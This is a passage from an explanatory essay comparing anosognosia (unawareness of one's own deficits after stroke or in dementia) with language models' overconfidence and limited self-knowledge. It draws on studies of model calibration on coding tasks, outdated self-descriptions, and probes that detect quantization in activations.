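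The threshold explanation is more convincing than the comparison with implicit awareness. The models' stated chances of success predicted nearly all their decisions, so a hidden estimate would explain little more. The models that earned more did so mainly by taking fewer contracts, and they improved only slightly at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. If they had some unreported knowledge of which tasks they would fail, it had little effect on their choices.

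This doesn't entirely rule out a separate record of failure. Barkan and colleagues inferred the thresholds from the decisions and grouped those decisions by profit so far, not by number of failures, so they could have missed a threshold that rose slightly with each failure. One could check by comparing contracts where a model had the same profit and stated the same chance of success, but had failed more often before one than before the other. If it declined more often after more failures, the failures would be affecting its decisions through something other than its stated confidence.

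### Estimates during longer tasks

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested models on longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in software projects. A model could use up to 70 tool calls to inspect and change the code. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

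For most of the ten model configurations, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

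A forecast that rises during a failing attempt resembles the second forecasts of Kirsch's patients, but the patients had just rated their attempt as a failure. A coding model halfway through a repair may have no clear sign that it is going wrong, because the deciding tests run only after it submits its work. Its growing confidence might reflect a failure to detect problems, not a failure to learn from them. Some of the Sonnet models did become better at telling their successes from their failures when they reviewed the finished work.

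As in the first experiment, the newest models tested were from late 2025. Developers have released several stronger ones since, and the results may not hold for them. It is unclear from Barkan's results whether stronger models would do better, because more capable models tended to learn better from the contracts, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

### Telling a monitoring fault from an updating fault

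Kirsch's three estimates can distinguish a patient who has failed to notice his failures from one who has failed to learn from them. With imaginary ratings for someone who cannot do the task at all, the patterns would be:

| | Forecast before | Rating of the attempt | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fault | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Updating fault | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Learns from the attempt | 8 | 1 | 1 |

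In the first row, the high second forecast follows sensibly from a false report, so the patient needs better information about what his arm did. In the second row he already has that information, and more of it may not help. One patient can have both faults, for instance if he rates the attempt at 5 and then forecasts 8 again.

The same three questions would work for a model. A researcher could ask for its chance of passing a set of tests, let it run them, ask for the result, and then ask for its chance on a similar task. Monitoring has failed if the model reports a pass when the log contains an error message, whereas updating has failed if it reports the error correctly but still estimates a 90% chance of passing next time.

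Barkan and colleagues didn't ask the models to restate their results, so they didn't test the middle step. The models that kept their high estimates in the contract experiment probably had a fault in updating, since the text stated every result in a plain sentence. A researcher could easily check this by asking a model, before each new contract, how many it had failed so far.

Another test would vary how clearly the evidence of failure is presented. If a model lowers its estimates when it is told that its code was wrong, but not when it has to work this out from a long log, its main problem is monitoring. The Claude Sonnet models loosely fit this pattern, becoming less overconfident when they were told that they had failed and more overconfident when they had to judge their own progress. But the two experiments used very different tasks, so this is only weak evidence.

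### Lesions that affect both

The brain damage in anosognosia suggests that both kinds of fault contribute. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* describes the largest study of this sort, with 174 right-hemisphere stroke patients who had a paralysed left arm, 95 with anosognosia and 79 without.

A stroke can impair a brain area without damaging it directly, by cutting the fibres that connect it to other areas. The researchers marked each patient's lesion on a standard brain, then used maps of fibres in healthy people to estimate which connections the lesion had cut. They compared the two groups after adjusting for age, lesion size, neglect, memory and several other factors.

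Anosognosia went with damage or disconnection in three systems:

- the *premotor loop*, which helps to plan and monitor movements
- part of the *limbic system*, which has a role in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself
- the *ventral attention network*, which picks out events that matter.

Damage to the first system could leave a patient unaware that his leg has just failed to move. The researchers link the other two to his wider belief that he can still walk as before. No single system accounted for the condition. The best-fitting statistical model combined the disconnections with direct damage to the insula, the temporal pole and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

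Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, reached a similar result by a rougher method. They collected 28 published cases of anosognosia, traced the lesions by hand from the published images, and compared them with those of 35 stroke patients who had weakness or paralysis without known anosognosia. No brain area was damaged more often in the unaware patients, but their lesions cut more of the connections between areas involved in attention, control and thinking about oneself. Both groups had similar disconnections in the pathways that carry movement commands.

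This comparison has serious weaknesses, most of which Monai and colleagues acknowledge. A published picture often shows only a slice or two of a lesion. Nobody had formally tested the comparison patients for anosognosia, and some had only mild weakness. Neglect was also much more common in the unaware group (22 of 28, compared with 12 of 35), and the researchers could not correct for it. The larger study did correct for neglect, so its similar result is more persuasive.

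Neither study measured how patients updated their beliefs. The researchers inferred each system's role from other studies. A large stroke can easily damage neighbouring systems together, even if only one of them matters for awareness. Both studies examined anosognosia only after right-hemisphere strokes.

Kirsch and colleagues looked for a direct link between lesions and updating. In their 26 patients, high forecasts after a failure on the left were associated with damage to the insula, nearby parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, and a fibre tract in the ventral attention network. These are roughly the areas one would expect from the larger studies, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory because they had too few patients for a strict statistical test.

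## When the stored picture of one's own abilities is out of date

When asked whether they can climb stairs, most people answer from a stored idea of their abilities, formed over years of climbing stairs, without testing it. A stroke can suddenly make that idea false, and if failed attempts don't change it, the patient will keep giving answers that were true before the stroke.

In *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, Aimola Davies, White and Davies retell a case that House and Hodges published in 1988. An 89-year-old woman had lost the use of her left side six months earlier. She knew that her left arm was weak. After the examiners demonstrated how severe her weakness was, she rated the strength of her left elbow and hand at 0 out of 10, and that of her left hip, knee and foot at 2. She still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would let her, although she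 could get about only in a wheelchair.

She had accepted that her leg was impaired but had not worked out what this meant for climbing stairs. Marcel and colleagues (2004) met several similar patients, who agreed that their left arm was paralysed but overrated their ability to tie a knot or shuffle cards. Aimola Davies and colleagues therefore distinguish failing to acknowledge an impairment from failing to appreciate its consequences. They count both as false beliefs, separate from failing to feel, at the time, that a movement has gone wrong.

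### A loss that has to be discovered

The neurologist Levine, who proposed the discovery theory in 1990, argued that losing a function produces no immediate experience of loss. A small example is the blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Nobody sees a hole there, and most people learn of it from a demonstration.

According to Levine's theory, losing feeling in an arm doesn't by itself make a patient aware of the loss. She goes on believing the arm is normal until she notices that she keeps dropping things or that her left sleeve is always empty, and works out why.

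Levine's theory seems to predict that patients who have lost more sensation will be less aware of their deficits. Marcel and colleagues found no such relation in 64 stroke patients and concluded that the theory was wrong. That conclusion may be premature, because they scored sensation on a coarse three-point scale, and the broad form of the theory requires only some disturbance in how the patient experiences the deficit, combined with some difficulty in thinking. But the broad form is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which disturbance or which difficulty.

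Marcel and colleagues also asked patients to predict how many digits they could repeat back in order, then tested them. Overestimates were more common among the patients who did worst, which fits the idea of an old self-model. Suppose two people could both repeat seven digits before their strokes, and both still predict seven. If one now manages six and the other three, the first overestimates by one digit and the second by four, even though they hold the same belief about themselves. But the pattern would also appear if the patients were simply giving a standard answer, as the researchers recognized, so it is suggestive at best.

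The larger difficulty is that every stroke patient starts with a self-model from before the stroke, and most revise it. An outdated self-model explains what the unaware patient believes, that she is as able as she used to be, but not why she hasn't revised it. To explain that, the theory has to include another fault, such as poor updating or memory loss.

The idea that patients rely on an out-of-date picture of their abilities can be tested. If it is right, a man whose left arm was already stiff before his stroke should describe the old stiffness, not a perfect arm. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that patients' explanations for their difficulties sometimes resemble an earlier illness, but these are scattered observations.

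### Choosing the easier errand

In the errand choice test, patients say which of two everyday actions they would find easier in their present condition. If unaware patients answer from a self-model formed before the injury, they should make the same choices as healthy people. Ramachandran had earlier offered patients similar choices and reported that those with anosognosia consistently picked the two-handed task.

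Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, used 16 pairs of drawings, each showing a one-handed and a two-handed action. They gave the pairs to 64 healthy volunteers, who chose between the actions once as themselves and once as if they couldn't move one arm. They then weighted each pair by the difference between the two sets of answers. For example, if 60% of volunteers chose combing their hair over folding a sheet of paper as themselves, and 85% did when they imagined they couldn't move one arm, a patient who chose combing would score 25 points.

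Cocchini and colleagues recruited 73 patients with damage to either hemisphere, all with a weak or paralysed arm, and dropped two who failed a check question. A patient who chose the one-handed action every time would score 405, and volunteers imagining a paralysed arm averaged 389. The team set the threshold for unawareness at 318, and 22 of the remaining 71 patients (31%) scored below it.

| | Average score |
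|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers, using both hands | 241 |
| Healthy volunteers, imagining one paralysed arm | 389 |
| Patients above the threshold | 387 |
| Patients below the threshold | 236 |

The unaware patients scored almost the same as volunteers with two working hands. Cocchini and colleagues conclude that these patients can still judge how hard a task is, and that their only mistake is assuming they can use both hands.

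That conclusion is an inference from the averages, since nobody asked the patients to judge the tasks for a healthy person. Picking at random would give an average of about 203, half of the maximum, which isn't very far from 236. But the two check questions make random picking unlikely. Each offered an obvious choice, such as drinking from a glass or pulling up a bush by the roots, and someone guessing would get both right only one time in four. If many of the 22 patients had been guessing, far more than two should have failed. A better test would be whether unaware patients and healthy volunteers agreed pair by pair.

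The same patients rated their abilities on the arm questions of the VATA-M. Eighteen were unaware on both tests, 15 only on the VATA-M and 4 only on the errand test. This is more disagreement than one would expect if patients answered both tests from one outdated picture of their abilities. Part of it may arise because the tests require different things. A woman who thinks her left hand is slightly clumsy will choose the comb over the sheet of paper, and so pass the errand test, but still badly underrate her difficulty with opening a bottle. This does not as easily explain the four who failed only the errand test.

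### A store of facts about oneself

The idea of a stored self-model is most developed in research on Alzheimer's disease, where many patients don't know how poor their memory has become. Robin Morris and colleagues have worked since the 1990s on the Cognitive Awareness Model, which *Anosognosia in dementia with Lewy bodies* calls the most widely accepted theory of anosognosia.

The model contains a *personal database*, a store of general facts about oneself, such as "I am good with names". It differs from memory for particular events, though events feed into it. A woman who forgets a neighbour's name should, on this model, go through the following steps:

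1. She registers what has just happened.
2. A comparison process sets it against the entry in the database.
3. If the two conflict, the mismatch passes to a further system, which makes her conscious of it.
4. The entry changes, so that next week she says "I'm not as good with names as I was".

*Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* describes the comparison and the update in much this way. Different domains, such as vision and movement, have separate comparison modules, which would explain how a person can be aware of one deficit but not another.

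The model includes several kinds of anosognosia. In *executive anosognosia*, the patient monitors and appraises her performance badly. In *mnemonic anosognosia*, she may notice a lapse, but her stored picture of her abilities never changes because the disease has damaged the hippocampus and other structures that form new memories. *Primary anosognosia* comes from a breakdown in the connections that bring the information together.

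In 2009, Mograbi, Brown and Morris called mnemonic anosognosia the *petrified self*. The patient can't add new facts about herself, but she keeps the older, consolidated ones, so she describes herself as she was before the illness.

### Does the self really stop updating?

Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) reviewed the evidence accumulated since then in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*. They report results on both sides, which matters because two of the three had proposed the idea themselves.

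The strongest evidence for it comes from Stewart and colleagues (2010), who asked people with Alzheimer's disease to estimate their memory performance before and after a test. The estimates were more accurate after the test, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as at the start. The patients had evidently noticed how they did and then forgotten it.

Silva and colleagues (2017) found something similar over a longer period. A course of memory training improved patients' memory and some of their judgments about it, but they still overestimated their performance when asked to predict it.

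Evidence also supports the other half of the theory, that old knowledge of oneself survives. In most studies, people with Alzheimer's disease recall their distant past better than recent years. They keep general facts about their own lives longer than memories of particular events. In some comparisons, patients with early disease know the older facts about as well as healthy people do.

Stroke patients also sometimes lose awareness again after being corrected. Willanger and colleagues (1981) studied 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and found 11 who admitted that they couldn't move a limb properly only after the examiner had shown them. Aimola Davies and colleagues note that the admission usually didn't last. But most people with anosognosia for hemiplegia regain awareness within weeks, while Alzheimer's disease gets worse. A permanent failure to store new facts is therefore a poor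 explanation for the typical stroke patient's unawareness.

Even for Alzheimer's disease, there are at least three problems with explaining unawareness by memory loss alone.

Some people with the disease predict their performance on a memory task fairly accurately. If they could consult only an old self-model, they should overestimate how well they will do. Lenzoni and colleagues reply that patients can base such predictions on the task in front of them, for instance on the length of the word list, without using the self-model. This is reasonable, but it means an accurate prediction can never count against the theory.

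A second problem is that monitoring is often impaired. Dodson and colleagues (2011) asked patients how confident they were in individual answers. The patients were worse than healthy people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though they accurately predicted how they would do on the task as a whole. Most brain-imaging studies link unawareness in Alzheimer's disease to the frontal lobes, which help people monitor what they are doing. Others link it to memory regions or to the connections between those regions and the frontal lobes. Lenzoni and colleagues now think that both problems may contribute, and that disconnection between the frontal lobes and memory regions deserves more study.

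The most serious objection is that people with memory loss from other causes are not always unaware of it. In the 1980s, Shimamura and Squire, among others, found that patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage could rate their own poor memory accurately. Patients with Korsakoff syndrome, an amnesia that usually follows long-term alcohol abuse, often deny the problem and confabulate. Both groups have great trouble storing anything new, so an inability to form new memories is not enough to stop a person from updating her idea of herself. Something further must be wrong in the patients who are unaware.

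The metaphor also makes the self sound more rigid than it is. El Haj and colleagues (2019) found that people with mild Alzheimer's disease could still tell a coherent story of their lives, and worried more than healthy people did about whether they were still the same person, which they would not do if their sense of self were completely fixed. Lenzoni and colleagues say they meant the term to cover only what patients tell others about themselves.

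### Where a model's description of itself comes from

A language model also answers questions about itself partly from old material, which comes from three sources. People wrote most of its training text before the model existed, so what that text says about AI systems mostly describes earlier ones. In post-training, developers can teach it particular statements, such as its name and the company that made it. In use, the model often receives a *system prompt*, which is text the developer places before the user's first message. It may give the date and list the available tools.

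The patient's self-model was once accurate. When a new AI model relies on text about earlier systems, it has to infer its own abilities rather than remember them, because that text never described it. Its answer is right only if the relevant facts haven't changed between those systems and the new one.

This also affects the direction of the error. A stroke takes an ability away, so an old self-description claims too much. A new model can usually do more than its predecessors, so a description based on theirs will tend to claim too little. The same mechanism can still produce overclaiming where a model has less than the description assumes, as some imaginary cases show:

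| Situation | What the model says | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems had no web search, but this one does | "I can't look that up" | Claims too little |
| The training text records how long programmers take | "This will take about three days", before finishing in ten minutes | Claims too little |
| The model had a tool for running code in post-training, but this product lacks it | "I'll run that for you" | Claims too much |
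| The training text describes a predecessor | Gives the predecessor's version number | Wrong, in neither direction |

The missing code tool comes closest to anosognosia, because the model had the ability before someone removed it. These cases follow from how developers build models, but they don't show how often current models make each mistake.

Where researchers have measured confidence, models overestimate themselves, as the patients do. In Barkan and colleagues' late 2025 tests, every model overestimated its success on short programming tasks. If the models had judged themselves by descriptions of weaker predecessors, they should have underestimated it. Outdated text therefore can't be the main cause of that overconfidence, but one model could easily underestimate some abilities and overestimate others. It might wrongly deny that it can search the web, yet give itself a 90% chance of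 correctly writing a program that it will get wrong.

### Can the prompt bring it up to date?

For a plain fact, such as today's date or whether a search tool is available, the obvious remedy is to state it in the system prompt. Indirect evidence suggests that models give such statements a lot of weight. When Asadi and colleagues told models that a message had an image attached, although it had none, the models mostly answered as if the image were there. A true statement about a tool might be just as effective. The same result also shows the danger of an outdated prompt. A developer who swaps in a new model and forgets to edit the prompt could introduce the error it was supposed to prevent.

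It is harder to tell a model its chance of success this way. A developer could write "you solve about half of these problems", and a model that used this information would lower its estimates. But a correct average wouldn't help it predict which problems it will fail, just as the invented Model A made the same prediction for every task. Even direct evidence had a limited effect in Barkan's contract experiment, where every model's average estimate stayed too high although the text included the results of earlier tasks.

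A correction in the prompt also lasts only while it stays in the prompt, because an ordinary conversation doesn't alter the model's parameters. If the next conversation starts without the line about the search tool, the model may again say that it can't search. The Alzheimer's patients' better estimates were similarly gone within an hour, but those patients had lost the use of a system that normally stores such information. The model has no such system unless the developer adds one, for example by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations.

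## Knowledge of a deficit that does not reach the report

Some patients say they can walk, then ask for help as soon as they try. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) quotes earlier clinicians' observation that others deny their paralysis but don't usually object to being confined to bed. Such patients deny the paralysis when asked but behave as if they had registered it, which researchers call *implicit awareness*.

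Everyday observations like these are weak evidence, because patients of all kinds stay in bed when nurses tell them to. Researchers have therefore looked for more specific signs in how patients respond to words about paralysis and how they pick up objects.

### Words about paralysis

Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, measured how emotionally threatening words affected patients' response times. Patients who knew about their deficits responded faster to these words, and patients with anosognosia responded more slowly. The effect seemed to come from new associations with words about disability. If so, the unaware patients must have stored something about their disability in memory since the stroke.

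Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, gave a harder task to 14 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and a paralysed left side, seven of whom had anosognosia. Patients saw sentences with the last word missing and had to finish each one with a word that did not fit. Given "He could no longer move his left …" (an invented example), a patient has to suppress "arm" and say something like "teapot". King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010) explains that if patients unconsciously knew about their paralysis, the emotional content of sentences about it should slow them down.

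Some sentences described deficits like the patients' own, some were unpleasant in other ways, and some were neutral. Compared with the aware patients, the unaware patients were slowed more by the sentences about deficits than by the other unpleasant ones. But when the unaware patients rated the same sentences separately, they denied that the ones about deficits applied to them. Six of the seven individually showed both the slowing and the denial.

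Fotopoulou and colleagues conclude that these patients have information about their paralysis but cannot turn it into explicit awareness. They suggest that this step depends on the insula, which the strokes had damaged in many of the unaware patients.

The slower responses have another possible explanation. An unaware patient may have spent weeks disagreeing with doctors and relatives who told her she was paralysed. She could hesitate at the subject because she associates it with these arguments, even if she has no knowledge of the paralysis. The aware patients heard the same words but had no reason to argue, so comparing the two groups doesn't rule this out.

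### How patients pick up a tray

Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, compared what 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage said they could do with what they did. The patients rated their abilities on the VATA-M questionnaire, then did tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Patients with anosognosia tended to approach the tasks as if both hands worked, so their actions usually matched their claims. But the two measures sometimes disagreed. Later researchers describe this as a double dissociation, in which some patients show unawareness only on the questionnaire and others only on the tasks.

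A questionnaire and a practical task can give different results because one is harder. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, avoided this by asking patients about an action and then watching them attempt the same action. They tested 12 patients with anosognosia and 12 who knew about their paralysis, on tasks with a saucepan, a basin, a tray with six glasses, an umbrella and a long rod.

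The examiner asked how many hands the patient would use to lift the object and hold it level. If the patient said two, the examiner demonstrated with both hands and then asked the patient to lift it. Someone who expects to use both hands grips one end with the right hand and leaves the other end for the left, while someone who knows that only the right hand works grips the object near the middle.

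Moro and colleagues measured the position of the thumb along the object, with 0% at the right-hand end and 50% at the centre. The aware patients said they would use one hand, and they gripped the centre. All the unaware patients said they could use two hands, but five of them still averaged above 25%, the researchers' threshold for implicit awareness. Neglect did not explain why the others gripped the right-hand end, because five aware patients with neglect averaged between 43% and 50%.

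In a second task, the 12 unaware patients tried five two-handed actions, such as clapping and dealing cards. They scored 3 points for recognizing the problem before starting an action, 2 for recognizing it during the attempt, 1 for recognizing it afterwards and 0 for not recognizing it at all. This measures emergent awareness. The results of the two tasks, averaged here from the patients' individual scores, were almost opposite:

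| Unaware patients | Average grip position | Emergent awareness (maximum 15) | Average days since the stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a grip above 25% | 30% | 3.6 | 97 |
| Five with a grip between 9% and 20% | 14% | 5.2 | 71 |
| Two who always gripped the right-hand end | 0% | 11.5 | 28 |

The two patients who gripped every object as if both hands worked were among the quickest to admit that they couldn't clap or deal cards. The five whose grip allowed for the paralysis admitted much less. Across all 12 patients, scores on the two tasks were negatively correlated (−0.68).

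### Hidden knowledge, partial knowledge or habit?

Moro and colleagues suggest that the comparator may still work in patients with implicit awareness. On this view, their brains detect that the left arm is not moving and adjust their actions, but the information does not affect what they say. The researchers also cite a theory by Vocat and Vuilleumier in which one system automatically registers errors that matter emotionally and another detects them consciously. A stroke could then damage the conscious system and spare the automatic one.

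Two of the five patients are weak evidence for hidden knowledge. One denied having any difficulty with everyday activities but gave no wrong answers in an interview about the paralysis of his arm and leg, so he may have gripped objects near the middle because of a paralysis he openly acknowledged. Another averaged 25.2%, barely above the threshold, and the difference between him and the patients without implicit awareness was not quite significant.

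The reverse case, verbal awareness without implicit awareness, is also less clear than it looks. The researchers describe one patient this way because he scored only 1 out of 23 in the interview, where higher scores mean less awareness, but gripped most objects at the right-hand end. However, he also said before each attempt that he would use both hands. What he said during the task therefore matched how he gripped, and both conflicted with his interview answers. He seems to have known in general that he was paralysed without applying this to the tray in front of him.

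The patients may know only part of the truth, for example that the left arm is unreliable. That would explain why four of the five patients gripped objects about halfway between the end and the centre. It is harder to reconcile with the second task, where the patients with the best grips were not the quickest to recognize their failures. They should have been if implicit awareness were a weaker form of the knowledge that aware patients have.

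Habit could explain the grips without any belief about the arm. A patient who has spent months lifting things with one hand may have learned where to hold them and now do it without thinking about the other arm. This fits the last column of the table, since the patients with the most central grips had generally been paralysed the longest. But the relation is weak, with a correlation of about 0.5 that isn't statistically significant in such a small group. One patient had a grip of only 10% after 147 days, and another reached 29% after 43 days.

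Patients could also have learned during the test. Each object appeared four times, so one tilting tray could have taught a patient to hold the next one nearer the middle. The published averages do not separate first attempts from later ones. A researcher could test the habit explanation by using unfamiliar objects and looking only at the first attempt.

Esposito, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Selective Attention*, describe how the brain might learn such habits. Circuits linking the midbrain with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, store the results of repeated experience and automatically direct attention to things that have mattered before. They consider implicit awareness in anosognosia a useful test case for this idea.

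The evidence from brain damage is mixed. Moro and colleagues linked a lack of implicit awareness to damage in the white matter near the basal ganglia and in the middle temporal cortex, which fits an account based on implicit learning. But in the sentence study, the unaware patients had more damage to the basal ganglia than the aware ones, and most of them still showed implicit awareness. The one who did not had more damage in the cortex. The two studies used different tasks, and both had too few patients to settle the question.

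In the errand choice test, unaware patients chose between actions much as people with two working hands do. If they had known about the arm and only been unable to say so, that knowledge should have influenced these choices, which didn't require them to describe their condition. The patients who used a central grip did not take this test, and some of them might have chosen well. Still, habit explains the grips better than hidden knowledge does.

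Habit explains the sentence results less well, since nobody practises finishing sentences with the wrong word. A learned association explains them better and, like habit, doesn't require the patient to believe that she is paralysed. Together, the experiments show that something related to the paralysis can change unaware patients' behaviour, but not that these patients secretly know they are paralysed. Whether they are protecting themselves from a painful truth is a separate question.

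### Asking a compressed model about itself

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activations directly, which makes it easier to find information missing from the model's reports. Izawa and colleagues did this in their study of quantization.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. A weight can take 65,536 values when stored with 16 bits, 256 with 8 bits, and 16 with 4 bits. Quantization rounds each weight to one of the available values. If these were 0.1 apart, for example, a weight of 0.137 would become 0.1. To limit the error, the software divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and chooses a separate scale for each group.

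The researchers used three methods to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Round-to-nearest takes the closest available value, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding on the model's computations.

Quantization often caused no measurable loss of ability, so only the badly impaired versions resemble a patient with a deficit. On two benchmarks of difficult questions, nearly all the 8-bit models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the originals. The exception was Gemma with AWQ, which lost 19 points on one and 23 on the other. The 4-bit versions generally lost more, and Qwen3-32B with round-to-nearest quantization fell from 69% to about 26% on one benchmark.

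Izawa and colleagues asked each model whether anybody had modified it internally, whether it was quantized, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They used 240 versions of each question and varied the order of the options, so that a model that merely preferred option A would not appear to know the answer. They switched off reasoning, so the models had to answer directly.

The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit models, including Qwen3-8B, said more often that they were quantized, but others hardly changed, and the results varied greatly between quantization methods. The researchers think the changes probably came from general damage to the models' performance. A badly damaged model may answer many kinds of questions differently, including questions about itself.

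They then put a question and the model's own answer into the conversation before asking about quantization, to see whether the model could recognize the problem from its own output. This didn't consistently help.

### A signal that the model does not report

The models might have failed because they had no information about their quantization, or because they had it and didn't use it. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues trained linear probes to tell apart the 16-bit version and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made using GPTQ with a group size of 128. Random guessing among the three would be right a third of the time.

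They first looked for signs of quantization in the text. Each version answered 3,000 questions, and the 16-bit model then processed all the answers. A probe trained on the resulting activations identified which version had written an answer just under 40% of the time. For Gemma, the probe recognized 4-bit answers 48% of the time, so those texts did differ slightly, but it was less accurate on the other two versions. A single answer therefore contained very little evidence of which version had written it, which helps explain why models did no better when they could see their own answers.

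For the internal test, they gave all three versions the same questions, so any difference in the activations had to come from the weights. They then trained probes on those activations. A probe using the last token of the question performed at chance at the input layer, which they had not quantized. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the first quantized layer, stayed there through the middle layers, and fell in the last third of the model, though never below 80%.

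The activations at one token can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Rounding the weights could change the arrow's length, its direction or both. A probe given only the length scored at most about 60%, while one given only the direction did as well as one given both, so the probes mainly detected a change in direction.

Each version of the model has its own fixed set of rounding errors, which affect its processing of every question. If these errors shift the activations consistently, a probe can learn to recognize the shift from labelled examples. The probe's high accuracy shows that the versions differ internally, but the model may not represent the fact that its weights have been rounded.

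### Teaching the model to report it

Izawa and colleagues next tested whether training could connect this signal to the model's answers. They used an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They attached the same adapter to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. They then gave all three versions the same text, asked each for the precision of its weights, and trained the adapter to produce the correct answer for each.

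Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on 20 wordings of the question not used in training. To check that the adapter was using internal differences, the researchers repeated the training on two of the models with three identical 16-bit copies, labelled 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit. Accuracy never rose above chance. The text was the same for all three versions, so the successful adapters must have used differences between the quantized models.

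But each adapter had learned to link particular patterns of rounding error to particular labels, not to recognize quantization in general. When the researchers attached the adapters to 8-bit models made with AWQ or round-to-nearest, the models answered "16-bit". Accuracy also dropped sharply when the group size changed, even with the method still GPTQ. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

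Training a model to judge text was less successful. The 16-bit models learned to compare answers from different versions, but they remained poor at judging one answer alone:

| What the model saw | Accuracy after training | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, to label as 16-, 8- or 4-bit | 35–39% | 33% |
| Two answers, to say which came from a given version | 58–64% | 50% |
| Three answers, one from each version | 61–63% | 33% |

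Given three answers, the models picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but often confused the other two. A weak answer is easier to recognize beside a better one. In an ordinary conversation, a quantized model has only its own answers, so it can't make that comparison.

### When a signal counts as knowledge

A person can break a rib without ever knowing it, even though a doctor can see the fracture on an X-ray. Similarly, a linear probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the probe is trained from outside the model with the correct labels, and the model itself may not use that information.

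One way to test whether a model uses a signal is to change it and watch the model's behaviour. For quantization, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Find the direction in the activations that best separates the 4-bit version from the 16-bit one.
2. Remove that direction from the 4-bit model's activations while it answers, or add it to the 16-bit model's.
3. Check whether the model's answer about its precision changes accordingly.
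4. Repeat the test with a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance might change the answer.

Lindsey's forced-word experiment was a test of this kind. Adding a pattern for "bread" changed whether the model accepted the word as its own. Izawa and colleagues mention altering activations as future work. Their untrained models answered much the same at 16 and 8 bits, so the signal evidently had little effect on those answers. It might still affect something else, such as how confident the models are.

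Researchers cannot alter a patient's brain so precisely, but they can stimulate it. Bottini and colleagues describe a patient whose awareness of his paralysis improved when researchers passed a weak electric current over his right premotor cortex. He improved only when he judged a movement he had just attempted with his eyes open. This suggests that stimulation helped him use evidence from the attempt without correcting his general belief about the arm. But this is one case, and the current affected a whole region of the brain, so the result doesn't show which signal was involved.

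Using a signal is still a low standard for knowledge. A thermostat uses room temperature only to switch on the heating. A person who knows the room is cold can also fetch a jumper, warn a visitor or work out that somebody left a window open. Likewise, a model that knows its weights have 4 bits should be able to conclude that it is quantized, and a model with 16-bit weights should conclude that it is not.

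The trained models did poorly by this standard. After learning to report their precision, the 8-bit and 4-bit models answered more often that they were quantized, but so did the 16-bit models. The models could not reliably use what they had learned about their precision to draw the obvious conclusion about whether they were quantized. The patients who gripped a tray near the middle seem similar, since their grip reflected some information about the paralysis, but they still said they could use both hands.

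### Probes for wrong answers

It matters to most users whether a model's next answer will be correct. To look for a signal of this in the model's activations, a researcher can record them just before each answer, mark the answers right or wrong, and train a probe to predict correctness on new questions. She can then compare the probe's AUROC with that of the model's stated confidence.

Suppose the stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.65 and the probe reaches 0.80. The activations then contain information about likely errors that is missing from the stated percentage. But if a classifier trained only on the wording of the questions also reaches 0.80, the probe may only be detecting how hard the questions are.

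Even a probe that beat both would not show that the model knew it was about to fail. In Barkan's contract experiment, the models' stated chances of success accounted for nearly all their decisions, which left little for a hidden estimate to explain. A private note from a model saying its answer was wrong would be better evidence than a probe, because the model itself would have written it.

Changing the signal would be a more direct test. If a model uses an internal estimate of its own errors, then strengthening the pattern that predicts an error should make it check its work or decline more often, even if the confidence percentage it states stays the same. Such a change in behavior would be a closer counterpart to implicit awareness than a probe's accuracy alone. If the behavior did not change, the probe might still help a user catch errors, but there would be no reason to attribute knowledge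 of them to the model.

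## Whether denial is motivated, and what training rewards

On a motivational account of anosognosia, a woman who has just lost the use of half her body has enough evidence to recognize her paralysis but cannot bear to accept it. A related question about a language model is whether training rewarded it for sounding sure. We can ask this without supposing that the model dreads anything.

### Denial as a way of coping

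Babinski noticed that some patients who ignored their paralysis had been very afraid of paralysis for years before, according to Gainotti's 2026 review. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn developed this idea into a theory that dominated the field for more than three decades. They held that everybody has a motive to deny illness, and that denial helps patients adapt to the stress of disability. They thought perfectionists and people who see illness as weakness were especially likely to deny it.

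To test this, they asked patients' relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before the stroke. Formica and colleagues report that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than patients who knew about their deficits.

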